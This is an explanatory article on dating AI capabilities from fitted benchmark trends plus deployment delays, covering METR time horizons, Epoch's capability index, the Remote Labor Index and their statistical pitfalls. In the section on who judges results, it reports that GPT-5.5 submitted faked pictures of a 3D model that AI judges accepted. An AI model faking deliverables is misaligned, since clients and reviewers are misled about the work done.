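# Forecasting when AI reaches a given capability from fitted trends and deployment delays, without assuming a view on AGI

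## What this kind of forecast is and what it leaves out

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) put dates on things that AI systems cannot do yet, or that people do not yet use them for. Many of the best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A more modest kind does without that term. It answers questions such as "when will an AI system complete a month-long software task half the time, and when will a tenth of firms use AI for such tasks?" It needs two ingredients: a curve fitted to past measurements of AI capability, and an assumption about how long people take to put a new capability to use. Put together, they make a sum:

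*date of use = date the fitted curve crosses the level + deployment delay*

The level is a stated score or task length on a stated measure. The deployment delay is the time between a capability first existing and its reaching a stated extent of use, such as use by a tenth of firms. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) explains that forecasters get the crossing date by picking an indicator, estimating its rate of change and solving for the date at which it reaches a threshold. Costa adds that the date is meaningful only if the target is concrete enough to check, the measurements are comparable, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

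### The sum with numbers in it

The measurements usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models. Forecasters mostly care about frontier models, meaning those whose measured performance was at or near the best when they were released.

For the month-long software task, the natural measure is the time horizon, introduced by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it from the model's successes and failures on tasks of known length. A task of about an hour might be writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task might be rewriting a financial testing tool to run thirty times faster.

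A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

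Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they counted a month of work as 167 hours. That is 200 times 50 minutes, or about 7.6 doublings, which would take about 53 months. Counting from February 2025, the trend reaches a one-month time horizon in August 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031. If it then takes four more years for a tenth of firms to use such a system, the date of use is August 2033. The four years are invented for this example, and in a real forecast, a forecaster would have to defend that number.

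The inputs to this example are out of date. Seven-month doubling from 50 minutes gives about two hours by November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that month, and METR's estimate for it was nearly five hours, as noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. A fit to newer measurements would therefore give an earlier crossing, but its highest measurements would be less reliable. Since May 2026, METR's tracking page has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a 167-hour level is about ten times that. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement.

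### Three shapes of growth

Everything before the plus sign depends on the shape of the curve. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, like money at compound interest, so the quantity always takes the same time to double, called the doubling time. Logistic growth looks almost exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling. Its inflection point is where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

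The table shows an invented time horizon, in hours, for each of the three shapes, starting at one hour. The exponential series doubles every half-year. The logistic series starts growing at nearly the same rate but has a ceiling of 40 hours. The superexponential series grows by a factor of 2 in the first half-year, 2.2 in the second, 2.4 in the third, and so on.

| Half-years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
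|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 24.9 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 230.6 |

After one year the three values lie within about 10% of 4 hours, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After three years the largest is nine times the smallest. The superexponential curve crosses the 167-hour level in just under three years and the exponential in about three years and eight months, but the logistic never reaches it.

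Real data allow the same dispute. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a superexponential curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for models up to November 2025. It fitted well, and its inflection point was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. They conclude that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve, not that progress will stall.

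### From capability to use to social change

Even people who agree on the curve can give dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts of AI often run together:

- **Capability existence:** an AI system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
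- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast its effects on the economy. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

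Separating the crossing date from the delay shows whether two forecasters actually disagree. Suppose Ana says that AI will do month-long software tasks in 2029, and Ben says 2037. If Ben also expects the first success in 2029 but was adding eight years for a tenth of firms to catch up, their forecasts don't conflict. If his crossing date is 2035 and his delay is two years, they disagree about the curve, and new test results can help show who is right. This method doesn't resolve every dispute. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often still reach very different conclusions.

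Precedents suggest very different delays. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both figures come from Sarma and colleagues, but the first measures a change in output and the second measures use, which can begin long before output changes. The forecast question therefore has to specify the extent of use. Adding the delay to the date when AI reaches the capability also assumes that the delay does not depend on the capability. Sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, and then the delay would shrink as capability increased.

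This kind of forecast estimates only when a capability will be deployed. It does not estimate when wages, growth or the balance of power between states will change as a result. Estimating those dates requires further assumptions about how AI use leads to such changes.

### Other ways to get a date

The most direct alternative is to ask experts, who know things that benchmarks don't record. Repeated surveys also show how their opinions change. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. But the answers depend heavily on the question. In the later survey, the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years after the median for outperforming people at every task. Full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but it is hard to believe that anyone who considered the delay carefully would estimate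 it at 69 years. Sarma and colleagues also report that wording can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Another approach is to estimate how much computing power the brain uses, or how much it would take to train an equivalent system, and project when developers will have that much. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10^16 operations per second and forecast human-level AI for 2029. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a more elaborate model, *Biological Anchors*, which gave a median of around 2050. With updated trends, models of this kind now centre on about 2030. The approach is weakest in its estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in them can move the date by decades.

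A broader version of this reasoning starts from how hard each task is in principle. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but that reasoning from first principles works much better for tasks it cannot do at all. His evidence is the record of people who extrapolated. For example, AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omits question answering, programming and mathematics.

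Erdil's own estimate shows what assumptions the alternative requires. He reasons that developers already have enough computing power to match what a brain uses over its first thirty years, so what they lack is a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations of search. Developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 so far, and Erdil expected the total to grow by three orders of magnitude by 2030. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the fifteen orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, so covering three of them gives a 20% chance of success. He halves that for possible errors in the model, then says that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The reasoning is clear, but the result depends almost entirely on the even spread over fifteen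 orders of magnitude, which Erdil adopts because nothing better is available.

Forecasting from a fitted curve doesn't require guessing what general intelligence needs, but it covers only tasks with a record of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, acknowledges this limit in *AI in 2030*. The study assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it should not, and it treats the resulting capabilities as a minimum. It also states that the method cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive, because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI and nobody knows which of the present gaps in AI's abilities further scaling will close. Erdil would add that most of the future economic value lies in those gaps, so forecasts based only on trends will tend to be too low. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who treats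 the minimum as a best guess.

### Why leave AGI out

One reason is that nobody can check when AGI has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was shown to work when it exploded. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but whether a system does so depends on what firms and regulators let it do as well as on the system itself. A definition based on test scores can be checked, but it only specifies a level on a benchmark, and calling that level AGI only adds confusion.

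A forecast of a capability level can be checked on a known date, whatever anyone thinks about AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on that scale, about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend gives a frontier level of about 4.4 units by October 2028.

The other reason is that people who disagree about AGI still need common ground for planning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, while some company leaders expect human-level systems within a few years. Both camps can accept the same curve up to 2028 and disagree about the deployment delay or about what happens beyond the range of the data. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of its longer study, calls the extrapolation of present trends "a strong baseline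 prediction", and people can depart from a baseline for stated reasons. Over longer ranges, however, the baseline itself may not be neutral, because the choice of curve already implies a view about limits.

### The steps in order

1. Choose a measure, a scale to plot it on, and the level that matters: here the 50% time horizon, on a scale where each doubling takes up equal space, and 167 hours.
2. Turn each model's test results into one estimate with a margin of error.
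3. Fit a trend to the frontier models by release date, and read off when it crosses the level.
4. Fit other plausible curves to the same data and see how far the date moves.
5. Decide whether calendar time is enough, or whether to model the causes of progress, such as computing power and AI's own contribution to AI research.
6. Correct for the gap between tidy test tasks and real work.
7. Add the deployment delay for a stated extent of use.
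8. Backtest the method: give it only the data available at some earlier date, and compare its forecast with what followed.
9. Report the result as a conditional projection, a statement of what follows if the listed assumptions hold, without a claim that they will.

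## Choosing the measure, the scale and the level to be reached

A forecast needs a measure that can keep rising for as long as the forecast runs. The percentage of test questions a model answers correctly usually can't. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, when guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% in early 2024, but GPT-4o scored 88.7% that year and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

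The best models scored so high on MMLU that it could no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years. A percentage score can support a forecast of when models will pass 80% on a test where they now score 50%, but it can seldom support forecasts that look much further ahead.

The time horizon has no ceiling, and people who have never seen the test can understand "a task that takes an expert a month". But to measure a horizon that long, researchers need tasks of that length and good estimates of how long people take to do them, which is why METR's 16-hour limit matters.

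Another option is to measure paid work directly. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to do this. It has 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July 2026 results, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the whole set was worth more than $144,000. Human reviewers compare each AI deliverable with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

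This measure is still a percentage, so it can't rise above 100%. It is also coarse at low scores, where 2.5% means six projects. But a score of 80% would matter even to people who don't care about benchmarks, so it is an attractive level to forecast.

### How the scale moves the date

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in late October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The time needed to reach 80% depends on what one assumes was growing steadily over the roughly twelve months between these scores.

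If the score grows steadily in percentage points, reaching 80% takes about another year, because the score rose by 38.8 points in the first year and has 38.7 to go. If the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) grow steadily, it takes about half a year. That ratio rose from 1 in 39 to about 0.7, a factor of 27, and reaching 80%, or four successes per failure, requires a further factor of 5.7. If the percentage itself grows exponentially, the wait is shorter still, because the percentage grew by a factor of 16.5 in the first year and now needs to grow by a factor of less than two.

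| What grows steadily | Implied score after 8 months | Time from 41.3% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 28% | about 12 months |
| Log-odds | 18% | about 6 months |
| The percentage, exponentially | 15.5% | about 3 months |

All three curves fit the two points perfectly, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in the July 2026 results, roughly eight months in, which is evidence against the straight line in percentage points but doesn't distinguish between the exponential and log-odds curves. The exponential passes 100% about a month after it reaches 80%. A log-odds curve can't pass 100%, so log-odds are the sensible default for a percentage. They do assume that a perfect score is possible, which it wasn't on MMLU.

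### One index from many benchmarks

Log-odds also make it possible to join benchmarks together. Suppose that the log-odds of a score rise in a straight line with a model's ability, on every benchmark, though faster on some than on others. Then results from many tests can share one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, rests on this assumption:

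*log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty)*

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At a steady 14 points a year, the recent pace, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and under a year on ARC-AGI.

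*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method. The researchers estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models link their tests, so the researchers dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The units are arbitrary. The researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reasoning, and on that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI notes that it has no maximum.

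Capability rose in a straight line over time, and the method did not force this result, because the fit uses neither release dates nor computing power. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the public scale, and dropping benchmarks at random barely changed the estimate. Epoch AI's newer fit gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

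To give the index a meaning, the researchers matched it to METR's time horizons:

*time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)*

The match is fairly close (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). A similar formula using only GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, has an R² of 0.75. The table applies the formula to a model that starts at GPT-4's level and gains 0.55 units a year.

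| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.80 |
| Time horizon | 4 minutes | 29 minutes | 3.6 hours | 28 hours | 210 hours |

Both rows describe the same progress, but the index rises linearly while the time horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year. People who disagree about whether AI progress is steady or explosive may therefore be looking at the same models. The formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every four months, though the study's main text gives a doubling time of around five.

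It also converts a level on one measure to a level on the other. A month-long task of 167 hours corresponds to 3.74 units. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain of 0.55 units a year reaches that level in August 2027, and the interval around that rate gives dates from spring 2027 to early 2028. The seven-month doubling time gave August 2029. Most of the difference comes from the faster growth in the index data, which start in 2023.

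#### The index's own forecast and backtest

The researchers translated their forecast of 4.4 units for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives these figures only if a week means all 168 hours. That is almost the same as METR's working month of 167 hours, so the forecast means about 17 months of full-time work, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 months. The result is also sensitive to rounding, since the formula gives 11 of these 168-hour weeks at exactly 4.4 units and 17 at 4.5.

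The choice of starting year matters more. When the researchers added the sparse data from before 2023, estimated growth fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for October 2028 fell from about 4.5 units to 3.8. By the same formula, the lower forecast means a time horizon 13 times shorter.

The researchers also ran a backtest, in which a line fitted to models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had picked that date as the hardest one they could find, and every model that advanced the frontier after it was a reasoning model. The result is respectable, but it is one test over one year, and a line fitted to the longer data series would have missed by more.

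The researchers also looked for a change of pace and found that the index's growth rate roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On simulated data, their method detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. An apparent acceleration therefore needs other supporting evidence. The researchers also used the index to estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Their estimate was about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no reduction to fiftyfold.

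#### What one number leaves out

Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which are better suited to forecasts about those fields.

Developers might also train for the benchmarks they advertise. The researchers checked this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a gap that equals less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

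There is also some reason to doubt that the scale is evenly spaced. A simpler model, in which scores rise linearly with capability between 0% and 100%, fitted the data equally well. Benchmarks show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but the estimated size of the gap depends partly on the formula used.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that involves no tasks. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain their predictions remain. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if there were four equally likely continuations. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI draw on an intelligence that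 comes from pretraining, and that developers should track perplexity together. He wanted them to set common limits on it and to cross each limit only when they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

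Improvement in the ECI sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while improvement in pretraining loss sped up in 2026. The gap is probably because reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This stage comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects.

This was the first of three objections from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which should mean it is stronger, but it scores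 137 to o3's 149. (Anthropic adapted this index from Epoch AI's and added mostly private benchmarks, so the reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing the two directly.) Kaplan also objected that developers can change a model's measured loss by altering how they train it or format the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

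Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much the first objection matters for open-weight models. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov doesn't settle whether this holds for the leading closed models, but if it does, a curve fitted to loss would miss about half of the progress.

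A more basic problem for a public forecast is that each company tests on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a model has reached 0.70. A forecaster inside a company might still find loss valuable as an early signal, but a given loss is a poor level for other people to plan around, because they can infer too little from it about what a model can do.

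### The same level in different kinds of work

A time horizon of 167 hours means little unless the kind of task is specified. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of between five and seven doublings. If both horizons double every four to seven months, computer use reaches any given task length roughly two to four years after software does.

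The WeirdML estimates err in the other direction. Ihle (2026), in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for GPT-5 on this benchmark, about six times METR's figure for the same model, and 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Ihle couldn't afford to pay people to do the tasks, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need. He had made his own estimates for three tasks beforehand, and these were three to eight times lower than the models', which could account for the whole gap with METR. The doubling time is less affected. It is 4.8 months with the models' estimates and 5.7 months after correcting them towards his own.

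Ihle's data give reason for caution about time horizons in general, because models did worse at reaching very high scores than modest ones even when the estimated human time was the same. He suggests that one task may need a single brilliant insight and another a lot of routine code, and that AI has a huge advantage on the second. 新智元 reports that the Remote Labor Index shows no link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI.

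It also seems to matter whether a computer can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to verify, so a curve fitted to coding tasks may be a poor guide to when models will choose good research directions. A high score on a broad index doesn't guarantee that a model can do real work well, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

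### A level that a stranger could check

A forecaster should therefore word the level so that a stranger can tell, on any given date, whether an AI system has reached it, without first deciding what counts as AGI. To do that, the forecaster has to answer four questions.

- Which tasks? The wording should name a fixed version of the test and include a rule for missing results. US export controls interrupted Claude Fable 5's run on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. It scored 16.1% on those, but would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others, so a level of 15% would have been in dispute.
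- What success rate, and how certain? An 80% score on a set of projects differs from an 80% time horizon, which is a predicted chance of success at one task length. The forecaster also has to choose between the central estimate and the bottom of its range. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so it passed 160 by one rule and missed it by the other.
- At what cost? In the July tests, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, with 24 hours for each. It also worked with a second AI agent that inspected the files like a demanding client and sent them back for changes. Without a limit on money, time and attempts, a large enough budget might reach the level years before anyone would pay for the result.
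- Who judges? AI judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human reviewers did. Its real score was 6.3%, so by their count it would have passed a 15% level. In one project it had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could only find out by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

A level that answers all four might read: "An AI system on public sale completes at least 192 of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects to a standard that human reviewers think a paying client would accept, with one submission and at most $150 and 24 hours per project."

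## Turning test results into an estimate for each model

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. This estimate summarises more than a thousand passes and failures. It is much less precise than it looks, because other reasonable analyses of the results give anything from about five to twelve hours.

### The tasks and the human timings

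This estimate uses a suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Five are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and METR counts each of them as eight hours. The other 66 are single steps of a programmer's work, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, and take up to 30 seconds each.

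METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the AI, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

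These timings are incomplete. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR leaves out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Other tasks have no usable timing, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relies on an expert's value instead for 29% of the tasks. Coverage is worst for the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the present suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Those five are probably the RE-Bench problems, where people had roughly eight hours to work, so their timings don't show how long they needed to finish. If so, METR has no human timing for any task longer than eight hours.

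The time a task takes humans is still a useful guide to how hard it is for AI. In the original suite, the logarithm of that time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

Each model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt. METR converts every score to a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human level, so partial progress counts as failure. People also review runs in which the model may have cheated.

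### From passes and failures to a curve

METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

*p = σ(β(log h − log t))*

- *p* is the model's chance of completing the task.
- *t* is how long the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- *log* is the natural logarithm, and *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

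When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. For any length, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. A task twice as long as the horizon therefore has odds of one to two, a 33% chance, if β is 1, and a 41% chance if β is 0.5.

The human timings supply *t*. For each model, maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of *h* and *β* that make its observed passes and failures most probable. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

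The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

1. Writing out σ gives p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).
2. Turning both sides upside down and subtracting one gives 1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β.
3. Solving for t gives t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### Why there is no 99% horizon

A reader can calculate the slope β from two published horizons, provided both come from the same release of the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons are 719 minutes at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. Their ratio is 10.3, so 4^(1/β) = 10.3, and β = log 4 / log 10.3 = 0.595.

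For 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99. The 99% horizon is therefore 719 × (1/99)^(1/0.595), which is 0.32 minutes, or 19 seconds.

| Success rate | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied horizon | 123 hours | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 19 seconds |

Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that Claude Opus 4.6, which completes twelve-hour tasks half the time, is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 19 seconds or less. But the only tasks that short in the suite are single-step questions, which are a poor test of whether an AI agent can work reliably. The estimate also depends heavily on the curve's slope. If all models share one slope, as METR has tested, the model's 50% horizon falls by under a third, to about 8.4 hours, while its 99% horizon rises more than sixfold, to about two minutes.

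The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, whereas the whole suite has 228. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be faulty, because faulty tasks limit the scores models can reach, as they do on MMLU. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% ones, which is plausible but untested.

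The 80% horizon is also less certain than it looks, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR estimated it at 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation and got 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it.

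Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation because METR fits it to easy and hard tasks together. Barry's statistical model also averaged over random tasks, yet its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. Moss conceded that METR's figure does not describe tasks of average difficulty, but did not accept that the 0.8-minute figure was wrong. Because two careful models of nearly the same data give such different results, an 80% horizon is a weak basis for a forecast about dependable AI.

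### How much the curve matters

In March 2026 METR published an audit of its own method, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, after finding a mistake. Its software had used regularization, which penalises large fitted values, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 above include the fix.

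Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. A steep logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but models occasionally do. In a maximum likelihood fit, one failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted 50% chance, so the best-fitting curve has a shallower slope.

METR showed the effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although no result got worse, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when performance improves, so the 12-hour estimate depends partly on the choice of curve.

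METR also tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. Some allowed for a small chance of failure even on the easiest task, and some let the data determine the curve's shape. The reasonable ones changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two, and most gave a lower 50% horizon than the published one. Other models' horizons changed less.

Fitting a more flexible curve doesn't always lower the estimate, however. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) required only that the success rate never rise with task length. This gave GPT-5 a horizon of 1.8 hours, about half of METR's newer estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes, but gave o1-preview 46 minutes, more than twice METR's 19 minutes. Chance results on a few tasks can move a flexible curve's estimate in either direction.

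METR compared how well the methods predict by hiding one family of tasks from the fit, predicting a model's results on it, and repeating this for every family and every model. Hiding whole families matters because a model's result on one crossword puzzle reveals a lot about its result on another. The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the lowest error on both measures, apparently because the data for a single model are too noisy to estimate its slope well.

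Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 26 models and improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their adjustment mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

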